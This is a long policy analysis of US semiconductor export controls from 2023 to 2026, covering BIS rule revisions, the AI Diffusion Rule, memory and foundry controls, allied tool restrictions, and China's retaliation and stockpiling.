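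BIS wanted the notifications so that it could judge the risk from chips in this range. Officials would also learn which products manufacturers were selling just below the limits, which is useful for preparing the next update. Goujon and Kleinhans argued that a company designing such a chip now had to allow for the risk that BIS would move the limits after watching how industry got around them, and they summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother".

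By late November 2023, the market research firm TrendForce was listing three new Nvidia models for China, according to TechPowerUp (2023). One was the H20, which later became a subject of US–China trade talks. The prospect of another update within a year or so evidently did not stop Nvidia from designing chips for the limits at the time, since even one year of sales in China could pay for the redesign.

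### More countries, and Chinese companies abroad

CSET counted 43 more countries where buyers now needed a license for the most powerful chips, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Nvidia named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among them in a filing to investors, quoted in Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA's China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs*. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Kyrgyzstan as an example of a likely transit country because it had traded few chips in the past and then showed an unusual increase.

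The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that officials would normally approve licenses for countries not under a US arms embargo. For those countries, the requirement mainly let BIS see where the chips were going. The exception was a buyer that was headquartered, or whose parent company was headquartered, in China or another embargoed country. CSET interprets the rule to mean that officials would probably approve the sale of an H100 to the Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud and refuse the same sale to Alibaba's Saudi subsidiary. A sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany also needed a license, which officials would consider case by case. BIS had never before used a buyer's headquarters in this way to prevent circumvention.

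Foundries found the new limits hard to apply because they had no technology for working out TPP or density from a customer's design file. BIS gave them a simpler warning sign. If a design had more than 50 billion transistors and would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need, the foundry had to investigate further before making the chip.

The revision left rented computing power unrestricted, and CSET expected BIS to take up the subject in the coming year.

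### What "at least annually" committed the government to

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said yearly updates were needed to keep pace with innovation and respond to circumvention. She did not name a month for the next update, describe a procedure for preparing it, or promise that the numerical limits would change. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, was vaguer in its press release. He said only that the agency would keep assessing technology and security and would "not hesitate to act as appropriate".

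Raimondo's statement was one cabinet member's public plan and bound nobody, but it led analysts at CSET and CSIS to tell their readers, and trade lawyers to tell their clients, to expect annual revisions. People would therefore at least notice a missed year. The plan was probably too loose for companies to plan around with confidence, yet definite enough to encourage Chinese buyers to stockpile.

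BIS amended the two 2023 rules in April 2024, mainly to correct and clarify them. For example, it created a separate exception for sales to countries where no notification was needed. The limits of 4,800 and 5.92 stayed the same. These changes were arguably too minor to count as the yearly update for 2024.

### The summit in San Francisco

BIS released the revision while the two governments were preparing for a summit. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on November 15, 2023, four weeks after the release and two days before the chip rule was formally due to take effect. The timing had been similar in 2022, when BIS issued its first rule in October and the two leaders met in Bali in November.

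American officials had prepared the Chinese government for the revision. In August, Raimondo and her Chinese counterparts agreed to exchange information about export controls. CSIS reported that US officials had briefed China on the new restrictions and predicted that the summit would be unaffected. A senior official told the reporter Josh Boak, however, that the government had not discussed the new parameters with China. Most likely, Chinese officials knew an update was coming but did not know the new parameters.

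The United States was therefore able to tighten the chip controls shortly before a summit without causing its cancellation. This is evidence that updates do not always disrupt diplomacy, but conditions in 2023 were fairly easy. No tariff truce depended on the meeting, and China had not yet restricted rare-earth exports as it would in 2025.

### China's graphite controls

On October 20, three days after BIS released the revision, China announced that exporters of certain graphite products would need permits from December 1. Graphite is mainly important for batteries. Goujon and Kleinhans list this measure and China's earlier restrictions on gallium and germanium as retaliation for US chip controls.

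The timing and China's earlier behavior support them. CSIS links the 2022 controls to China's ban on Micron's memory chips in critical infrastructure and to the gallium and germanium licensing. It thought China was unlikely to respond in kind to the 2023 revision but almost certain to react in some way.

The graphite controls may well have been a warning to Washington, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that. The Chinese government said that the controls were not aimed at any particular country. Three days is a short time to prepare an export control, though China had known for months that a US update was coming and could have had a measure ready. Graphite has much more to do with electric cars than with AI chips, and the European Union had recently opened an investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars, so the controls could have been a warning to Brussels.

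China had required permits rather than imposing a ban, and the United States did not withdraw or soften the chip rule.

### The cost of waiting a year

BIS could have known about the A800 well before it revised the rules in October 2023, because Nvidia had confirmed the chip's existence 344 days earlier. The H800 had been public for about seven months by then. Chinese companies could legally buy both chips throughout that time.

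SemiAnalysis put shipments of the two chips to China at "hundreds of thousands". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion by mid-2023, according to a Chinese report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023). That total includes some A100s ordered before the government stopped their sale, so it does not measure how many chips were sold through the gap in the rules. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that Chinese companies bought enough chips to train advanced AI models.

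Another year's delay would have added many more chips. Fortune (2023), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, later reported that Chinese customers had placed orders worth about $5 billion for delivery in 2024. At $10,000 a chip, the average price in ByteDance's orders, that would buy 500,000 chips. The true number was probably lower, because the H800 was the more advanced product and likely cost more than that average.

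BIS had allowed 30 days before most of the new provisions took effect, partly because commenters on the 2022 rule had asked for more time to adjust. Nvidia was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the mid-November deadline when the government told it that the restrictions applied to its main data-center chips immediately. Goujon and Kleinhans date this change to October 23, six days into the notice period.

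BIS could have acted in the same way a year earlier. The government had stopped sales of the A100 in August 2022 by notifying Nvidia directly, before there was any rule, and it could have sent another notice when the A800 appeared in November. A second notice would have limited sales while BIS worked on a better test, though the revision would still have been necessary because Nvidia might have responded with another design. An annual review is a reasonable way to reconsider limits and measures, but it is too slow on its own when a manufacturer can start selling a new product within a month.

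The revision also did not affect chips already in China. CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on their stockpiles in the short term, and TrendForce expected them to keep buying whatever A800s and H800s remained in stock. TrendForce predicted that the share of AI hardware shipments going to ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent would fall from about 6.3 percent in 2023 to less than 4 percent in 2024, according to TechPowerUp.

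## December 2024 and January 2025: a late update and a withdrawn one

BIS released its second yearly update on December 2, 2024, 412 days after the first and about six weeks late. The presidential election took place during those six weeks, and the outgoing administration had 49 days left. By mid-January it had issued two more large rules. The Trump administration kept the December package and one of the January rules. It refused to enforce the other, the AI Diffusion Rule, but that rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

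In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted the minor corrections of April 2024 among its updates, so it might have disputed that the December update was late.

### Four months of warning

Reuters reported on July 31, 2024 that the administration planned to issue new rules in August and to add about 120 Chinese organizations to the Entity List. No rule came out that month. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told its members to expect one before Thanksgiving, with up to 200 additions to the list, but none had come out by then either.

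In early August, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that Huawei, Baidu and some Chinese startups were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they expected US controls. They had increased their purchases early in the year, before the press had reported any date for a rule. One source put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at about 30 percent in the first half of 2024. That figure includes ordinary purchases, and demand for HBM was growing in most places, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese companies stockpiled.

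Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the HBM control took effect on December 2, but exporters had until December 31 to comply. This grace period is hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing argument that issuing rules without notice prevents stockpiling.

The best-supported explanation for the delay is the talks with allies. Washington wanted Japan and the Netherlands, which have leading toolmakers, to adopt matching controls, and the final rule made allowances for countries that did. American toolmakers also lobbied against restrictions that foreign competitors might escape. Disagreement between departments may also have contributed, but there is less public evidence for it. BIS also seems to have been short of time or staff. More than a year after the October 2023 rules,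 it was still reviewing the public comments on them.

### The memory control

An AI processor constantly fetches data from memory and sits idle when the memory is too slow. HBM reduces these delays by stacking memory chips beside the processor. By 2024, Chinese companies could design their own AI chips, but they relied on imported HBM to build them. BIS had already restricted the chips China could buy and now wanted to slow its domestic production as well.

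The new control uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimeters

Stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter need a license for export to China and the other embargoed countries. A 100-square-millimeter stack would cross the limit at 200 gigabytes per second. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. A chip designer could have gotten around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks, much as one could have gotten around a limit on TPP alone by splitting a processor in two.

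South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, so BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to it. By default, officials would deny license applications for sales to Chinese buyers and approve those for sales to foreign companies operating in China.

The control covers only HBM sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, the TPP and performance density of the finished chip determine whether it needs a license. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, which contains HBM, to China. The December package, the second yearly update, also left the chip limits at 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for performance density, although both were becoming outdated.

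BIS created an exception for American and allied companies that send HBM to packaging plants in China. The memory must have a density below 3.3, the designer of the finished chip must buy it directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the plant. A plant owned by an American or allied company must confirm in writing that it used the memory and shipped the chips to their designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them. If there is a discrepancy of more than 1 percent, the exporter must stop further shipments until it has explained the difference, and it must report any unexplained discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

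### The Entity List additions

BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List and modified 14 existing entries. The additions included chip factories, toolmakers and, less commonly, investment companies that BIS accused of acting for the Chinese government. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes all 140 as Chinese. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) that some were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

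The names helped exporters because the end-use controls depended on what a seller knew about the buyer's factory, and an outsider could rarely be sure whether it made advanced chips. Commenters had asked BIS to name such factories, and BIS cited those requests in December. For some of the listed companies, BIS also extended US controls to foreign-made tools. BIS expected the package to produce about 200 more license applications a year, according to WorldECR (2024).

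The package came late enough that Congress could cancel it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn a recent rule by passing a resolution. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned clients that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said Republicans would use the act to scrutinize late Biden rules. Congress did not use it against the December package.

### China's ban on mineral exports

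On December 3, China's Ministry of Commerce announced it would in principle no longer allow exports of gallium, germanium or antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in chips, radar and infrared sensors, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. The ministry also tightened checks on graphite bound for American buyers.

The evidence for retaliation is much stronger than it was for the graphite permits of October 2023, which applied to every country. This time China named the United States and acted within a day, and it had already lodged "serious protests" about the chip controls, according to WorldECR. The speed also suggests that Chinese officials had used the four months of press reports to prepare.

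China's response was also harsher, since it imposed a ban on the United States alone, while its earlier measures had required permits. BIS did not withdraw anything, and it issued two more rules within six weeks. The ban outlasted the Biden administration, which had provoked it, and China suspended it only in November 2025 as part of the trade truce.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In late 2024, a part made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, turned up inside a Huawei AI processor. Huawei was on the Entity List and could not order such a part, so another customer apparently had. BIS had been telling foundries since October 2023 to investigate any design with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the foundry still had to judge what its customer was doing.

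In January 2025, BIS began requiring a foundry that makes an advanced logic chip, on a process of roughly 16 nanometers or smaller, to presume that the chip exceeds the AI chip limits and is meant for data centers. The foundry needs a license unless it can overcome this presumption.

The easiest way is to have a trusted customer. BIS published a list of approved chip designers, which companies can apply to join, and also recognizes a class of "authorized" designers. Otherwise, the foundry can show that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A foundry can estimate that number from a design file, which it cannot do for TPP. The count has to cover the whole package because a packaging company can join several pieces of silicon into one chip. If an outside company does the packaging, that company must be on a second approved list. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls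 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes both lists, a vetting form for customers, and new reports to BIS.

BIS also scheduled increases in this test's transistor limit. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Companies can plan around those figures, and BIS does not need another rule to keep the limit from becoming stricter in practice as ordinary chips gain transistors.

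The same rule corrected part of the December package. In December, BIS had redefined "advanced" memory chips by the size of their memory cells and the amount of data they hold per square millimeter. Six weeks later it tightened both limits to cover more products, according to Cleary Trade Watch, lowering the storage limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. It also added a test based on the number of vertical connections used to stack memory. The quick correction suggests that BIS chose the December figures in haste, though it also shows that the agency can revise its limits within weeks.

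### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before the inauguration. Until then, exporters had needed a license for the most powerful chips only in certain countries, most of them adversaries or possible transit points. The new rule extended the requirement to every country, with exemptions that depended on the buyer.

Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, needed no license if their companies were also based there, but each had to certify that it would not pass the chips on. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) slightly overstated this exemption by promising these allies "no restrictions". China and the other embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial, as before. Most of the world, including 17 of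 the European Union's 27 members, fell between these two groups.

A Polish company, for example, could have bought a small number of chips each year without a license. Its supplier would have needed a license for a larger order. BIS would normally have granted one until Poland had used up its national allocation, and refused after that. Poland could have doubled its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. A company that wanted more chips could have applied to become a "national validated end user", with a separate and much higher limit.

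The rule, archived in AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set these limits in TPP. Dividing them by the TPP of an Nvidia H100 (15,832) gives the round numbers that the White House used in public.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National allocation after an agreement | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
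| National validated end user, per country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

American and allied cloud companies could apply for "universal" status, which would let them build data centers in most countries under a single authorization. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. Every validated company also had to meet strict security standards, remove certain Chinese equipment, and report its chips to BIS twice a year.

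The rule also introduced a new control on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. BIS required a license to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and would normally have refused one for companies based outside the allied group. The control did not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that closed models less capable than the best open one were also exempt, whatever their size.

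Under that last provision, the threshold would have risen automatically whenever someone published a better open model. The limit for a national validated end user rose each quarter, starting at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, and BIS was to review the national allocations every year with State, Defense and Energy. Although complex, the Diffusion Rule came closer to an update cycle than anything BIS had issued for AI chips before.

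### The argument over the rule

The Biden administration presented the rule as a way to spread American AI while keeping control of it. It wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails", and thought friendly governments would accept security conditions in exchange for a reliable supply of chips. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. The rule would also have made smuggling harder, because transit countries could no longer have imported unlimited chips. The administration expected most orders to become simpler, since universities and hospitals rarely need more than 1,700 chips.

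On the day the rule came out, Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. The White House pointed to ten months of discussions with companies, members of Congress and foreign governments. These accounts can both be true, because officials can consult widely without showing anyone a draft. The Trump administration's Commerce Department later called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" (quoted in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

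Much of this depends on what a country would do when it reached its limit. If it could buy comparable chips from China, the United States would lose the sale and the influence that came with it, but if China had none to spare, the limit would give Washington bargaining power. In early 2025, Chinese companies could hardly meet demand at home, which supported the administration's case in the short run. But governments plan data centers years ahead, and a country that expects to reach the US limit has a reason to help a Chinese supplier grow.

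The objection about second-tier treatment is harder to answer. EU members such as Poland had done nothing to suggest that they diverted chips, and the rule split a single market in which companies move goods freely.

Later events gave more support to the rule's concern about diversion. In November 2026, the Trump administration itself extended license requirements to five more countries because of the risk that chips would reach China through them. It selected specific countries it considered risky, whereas the previous administration had applied the requirements worldwide and exempted friendly countries.

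### Eighteen months unenforced

The rule took effect on January 13, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS explained that it was allowing time to prepare and comment because the requirement was new, worldwide and affected a fast-moving industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025) noted at the time that the delay also left the decision to the next president.

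On May 13, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The release was unclear about whether the rule had been rescinded, since the web version said the department had "announced" a rescission and the PDF said "initiated". Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was finished.

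The Diffusion Rule was then still legally in force, but officials had promised not to enforce it. It had also overwritten parts of the older rules, so a supplier checking whether it needed a license for Saudi Arabia, for example, would have found the unenforced worldwide requirement instead of the narrower one from 2023. It was unclear whether the narrower requirement still applied. BIS treated it as if it did, and in May 2026 it had to remind exporters of existing requirements for Chinese companies abroad.

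The uncertainty extended to provisions that companies liked. The rule had created an exception for sending chips abroad for manufacturing and storage, and the blanket promise not to enforce the rule left unclear whether companies could still rely on that exception. Pillsbury, a law firm, wrote that companies were left to make "risk-based decisions". For a large exporter, that meant paying lawyers to work out what the agency probably intended. The press release had not repealed the rule, so a cautious company would also have allowed for the possibility that a future administration would enforce it.

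Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether Commerce could refuse to enforce the rule without telling Congress. Commerce argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the refusal was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to both houses before it took effect. GAO accepted that agencies may set enforcement priorities, but said this policy covered every company and every part of the original rule. BIS continued not to enforce it.

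A replacement had reached the White House for review on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had planned to rescind only parts of the rule and add a simpler framework. On November 19, 2026, BIS removed most of the rule in the same document as its controls on remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed the model-weight control, among other provisions, but kept the exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

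BIS took 18 months after the press release to remove the rule, although legal procedure allowed it to restore the old text in May 2025 with a short rule and no prior notice. It probably waited because it wanted to repeal and replace the rule together, and the administration had not settled on a replacement. Companies would have been better off if BIS had repealed the rule first and issued a replacement later.

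A rule issued in the last weeks of a president's term can survive a change of administration. The December package did, and so did the foundry rule, although companies did not have to meet its new requirements until eleven days after the inauguration. In November 2026, BIS even narrowed the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption. Those two rules were aimed mainly at China, and the new administration agreed with their purpose. The Diffusion Rule restricted friendly countries and major American companies, which had four months to lobby officials who had not helped write it.

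Releasing the Diffusion Rule on the yearly schedule, at the October anniversary, would not have brought its requirements into effect before the inauguration. With the same four months' notice, companies would not have had to comply until February 2025. BIS would have had to publish the rule by late September 2024 for the requirements to begin in time.

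## Chip-making tools and the allied governments

American companies design most of the advanced AI chips that China wants, so BIS can tighten a chip limit largely on its own. It has less freedom with chip-making tools, because an advanced chip factory needs equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the most important machines are Dutch. If Washington restricts only American toolmakers, Chinese factories can buy from any foreign competitors that sell comparable machines. The Dutch government has followed each round of American tool controls four to eleven months later.

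### Which machines matter

A factory builds a chip on a silicon wafer in layers. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, projects a pattern onto it with light (lithography), etches away the unwanted material and inspects the result for defects. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make much of the equipment for deposition, etching and inspection, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes in deposition and etching. Lithography depends mainly on one Dutch company, ASML.

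ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns and cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. The older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV. The better DUV machines, called immersion machines, use a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML ships about 90 percent of them.

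Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with immersion machines by exposing the same layer two, three or four times, a technique called multi-patterning. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometer chips made this way in 2022. The extra exposures take time and cause defects. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work. Huawei, SMIC's main customer for such chips, has been willing to pay. The US and Dutch governments have therefore argued about which immersion machines to control.

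### How US rules reach a Dutch machine

BIS can claim authority over a foreign-made machine because of the American parts inside it. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer in California. Normally a foreign product bound for China falls under US controls only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. In October 2023, BIS lowered that threshold to zero for certain immersion machines going to advanced chip factories in China, so a single controlled part was enough. BIS can also use the foreign direct product rule, which depends on the technology used to make a product.

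The 2023 provision exempts machines that the exporting country controls itself. An allied government can therefore take back licensing of its own company's exports from Washington by adopting the same control. In December 2024, when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made tools, it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries.

Like the 2024 exemption for quantum computers, these exemptions give allies a reason to adopt matching controls. They also mean BIS does not have to police a Dutch company against the Dutch government's wishes. But with the exemptions in place, an American update does not fully cover the market until the allies update their own controls.

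### Three rounds of controls

| US step | Allied step | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022: tools for advanced chip factories in China | Japan, July 23, 2023: 23 types of tool | 9½ months |
| October 7, 2022: the same controls | Netherlands, September 1, 2023: ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines | 11 months |
| October 17, 2023: NXT:1970i and 1980i machines for advanced factories | Netherlands, September 7, 2024: the same machines, for any buyer outside the EU | 11 months |
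| December 2, 2024: more types of tool and related software | Netherlands, April 1, 2025: some measuring and inspection equipment | 4 months |

The United States first restricted sales of chip-making tools to China without its allies. In 2022 the Commerce Department sent letters to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA restricting their shipments to advanced Chinese factories, and BIS turned these restrictions into a general rule that October. An American company now needed a license to equip a Chinese plant that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips beyond certain limits. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell many of their machines to the same plants.

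In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington and reportedly agreed to restrict tools above certain performance levels. They never published the terms. Japan's controls took effect that July. The Dutch government announced its plans on March 8, published the measure on June 30 and began to apply it on September 1. Foreign trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) that the notice would give companies "the time they need to adapt". The Dutch controls took effect eleven months after the US controls of October 2022, and more than half of that lag came after the March announcement.

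ASML continued to deliver some of the newly controlled machines to China after September 2023, under a license to ship them during that year. It told Chinese customers not to expect any from 2024 onward. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed on New Year's Day that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of that license, which affected a small number of customers. Some Chinese factories therefore had nearly 15 months after the first American rule to receive ASML's best immersion machines.

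The first Dutch measure also affected ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, but left out ASML's mid-range immersion models. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* cites a Reuters report that Washington was not satisfied. That October, BIS used the zero-percent provision to restrict two of the omitted models itself. The restriction applied only to what ASML called "a limited number of advanced production facilities", so other Chinese factories could still buy the machines without an American license.

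The Dutch government took over licensing of those two models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, from the United States in September 2024. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on the company's finances. For Dutch officials, the issue was who controlled the licensing. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) said the step should ease tension between the two governments. The Dutch requirement was wider than the American one because it applied whichever factory the tools were going to, but the Dutch government decides each application on its merits, with no presumption of denial.

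The December 2024 package had the shortest lag. BIS restricted more types of tools, along with software that could adapt DUV machines for multi-patterning. On January 15, 2025, the Dutch government announced it would add a small set of measuring and inspection machines to its own list from April. *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the rule covers systems designed to find defects of 21 nanometers or smaller. The most advanced factories look for defects below 10 nanometers, so the rule covers much more than the newest machines.

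The allies did not necessarily agree any faster in that round. BIS had spent months negotiating with The Hague and Tokyo before it released the package, so some of the delay that used to follow an American rule now came before it. Washington can publish first and leave a gap for foreign sellers, as in 2022, or wait for its allies and miss its own date, as in 2024. It would still face that choice under a yearly schedule unless the allies followed the same schedule.

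The Dutch measures have come at fairly regular intervals, in September 2023, September 2024 and April 2025, but no Dutch minister promised an annual update. Each measure followed an American one. The rules are "country-neutral", meaning they name no target and require a license for every destination outside the European Union. The CSIS translation *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* shows that the first regulation defined the controlled equipment by its technology or performance. Such definitions can go out of date, as the American chip limits can.

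### Buying ahead of the controls

Chinese companies had good reason to buy early, and their purchases rose steeply. China's share of sales rose from 27 percent in fiscal 2023 to 37 percent in fiscal 2024 at Applied Materials, and from 26 to 42 percent at Lam Research, according to the companies' annual reports. China accounted for about 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2024. ASML sold nearly $12 billion of goods and services to China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of its sales of immersion machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

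China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen. A Dutch member of parliament put it at 33 percent for 2025 in a question published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, 2026). In October 2026, ASML expected about 20 percent for the year, according to the Chinese state-run *Global Times* (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026).

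Stockpiling probably explains a good part of the surge, but how much cannot be determined from the sales figures alone. Sales would rise and then fall if Chinese buyers had brought their orders forward. However, demand for AI chips has also led factories outside China to buy far more equipment since 2024, which would shrink the Chinese share even if Chinese purchases held steady. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese demand remained strong and that new factories would support it in 2027 and beyond. Chinese firms were also building many plants for ordinary chips, which most of the controls do not cover.

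The American Enterprise Institute blames the slow Dutch response for giving Chinese companies a "two-year window" to stockpile. That is about right for the NXT:1980i, which most Chinese factories could buy without a license until September 2024. The window was eleven months for the NXT:2000i and later models.

The think tank also estimated how many wafers China could process with the machines it bought in a single year. ASML shipped 129 of the relevant immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and China's 70 percent share comes to about 90. Running without a break, one machine can expose a wafer about 2.4 million times a year, so 90 could make about 216 million exposures. A 7-nanometer chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a factory has to repeat about a dozen of the most critical ones. At 100 exposures per wafer, the 90 machines could process about 2 million wafers a year.

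Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies for AI chips. Even at only ten working dies per wafer, that would require 160,000 wafers, less than a tenth of what the immersion machines could theoretically process. The capacity available for Huawei's chips is lower, because machines stop for maintenance and most of them make other products. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, a shortage of immersion machines is not limiting Huawei's output today, and a ban on new sales would take years to have much effect.

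This may be why the think tank also wants to stop ASML from servicing the machines it has already sold, which need specialized maintenance about every six months. A service ban would make stockpiling machines less useful, because buyers can't stockpile the maintenance. It would also strain relations with the Dutch government much more than a limit on new sales would, since ASML itself often does this work in China.

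ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that tighter limits on DUV sales would speed up China's development of competing machines. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound for equipment that Chinese firms are close to making. It applies less to EUV machines, which Chinese companies could never buy and have not yet matched.

### Yearly licenses for Samsung and SK Hynix

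Two South Korean companies have been working under a roughly annual cycle. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. When BIS restricted tools in October 2022, it gave both companies a one-year exemption so that these plants could keep running. In 2023 it replaced the exemptions with an open-ended authorization under its Validated End-User program, which let the companies bring in most American equipment without a license.

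The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended that arrangement on August 29, 2025, arguing in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. The companies had 120 days from the rule's publication to obtain licenses. BIS said it intended to let them operate their existing plants but not expand capacity or upgrade technology.

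The approvals came at the end of the notice period. Semicon Leaders Asia's *U.S. Approves Limited Chip Equipment Exports to China for 2026* (2025) reported them on December 31. They covered shipments for 2026, after which the companies would need new ones. According to Kwon's Korean-language article for iNews24 (2026), the permits for 2027 had apparently not arrived by early December 2026.

Under this system, the government has to make a decision every year. If BIS does nothing about the Korean licenses, shipments of American tools have to stop, whereas a chip limit stays in force until BIS changes it. An expiry date therefore puts pressure on officials that a promise to review a rule does not. But it gives companies little certainty, because they know when their permission ends but not when they will hear about the next one.

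Factories usually order equipment many months ahead, so a decision in the last week of December is of limited use for planning the following year. In August 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were increasing their spending on equipment in China through 2027 and upgrading production lines for NAND, the common type of flash memory (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). Access to Western tools was becoming less predictable, which gave them a reason to buy while a license was valid. The upgrades suggest that BIS has been more lenient than it said it would be in 2025, or that it does not count improvements to existing lines as upgraded technology.

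Expansion has been harder. According to Wang's *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (2026), the US government was withholding American tools from the Dalian plant in November 2026, which put at risk a $45 billion investment in New York that faced a year-end deadline for a tax incentive. Solidigm, the SK Hynix subsidiary behind the project, had hoped to pay for two American factories partly by expanding in Dalian. Kwon cites a December 4 Reuters report that Solidigm had dropped the plan, but the company said only that it was considering various options and had settled nothing.

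The yearly licenses were not clearly to blame for this, since BIS had said in 2025 that it did not intend to license extra capacity. But a company may keep hoping while an approval is delayed. If BIS had refused promptly, Solidigm would have known months earlier that it needed another source of money.

### Tool controls in 2026

In April 2026, the Commerce Department sent letters ordering several companies to halt some shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. This was the best-documented new American restriction on tools that year. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were believed to be among the companies, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business was preparing a 7-nanometer process in Shanghai, and Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC.

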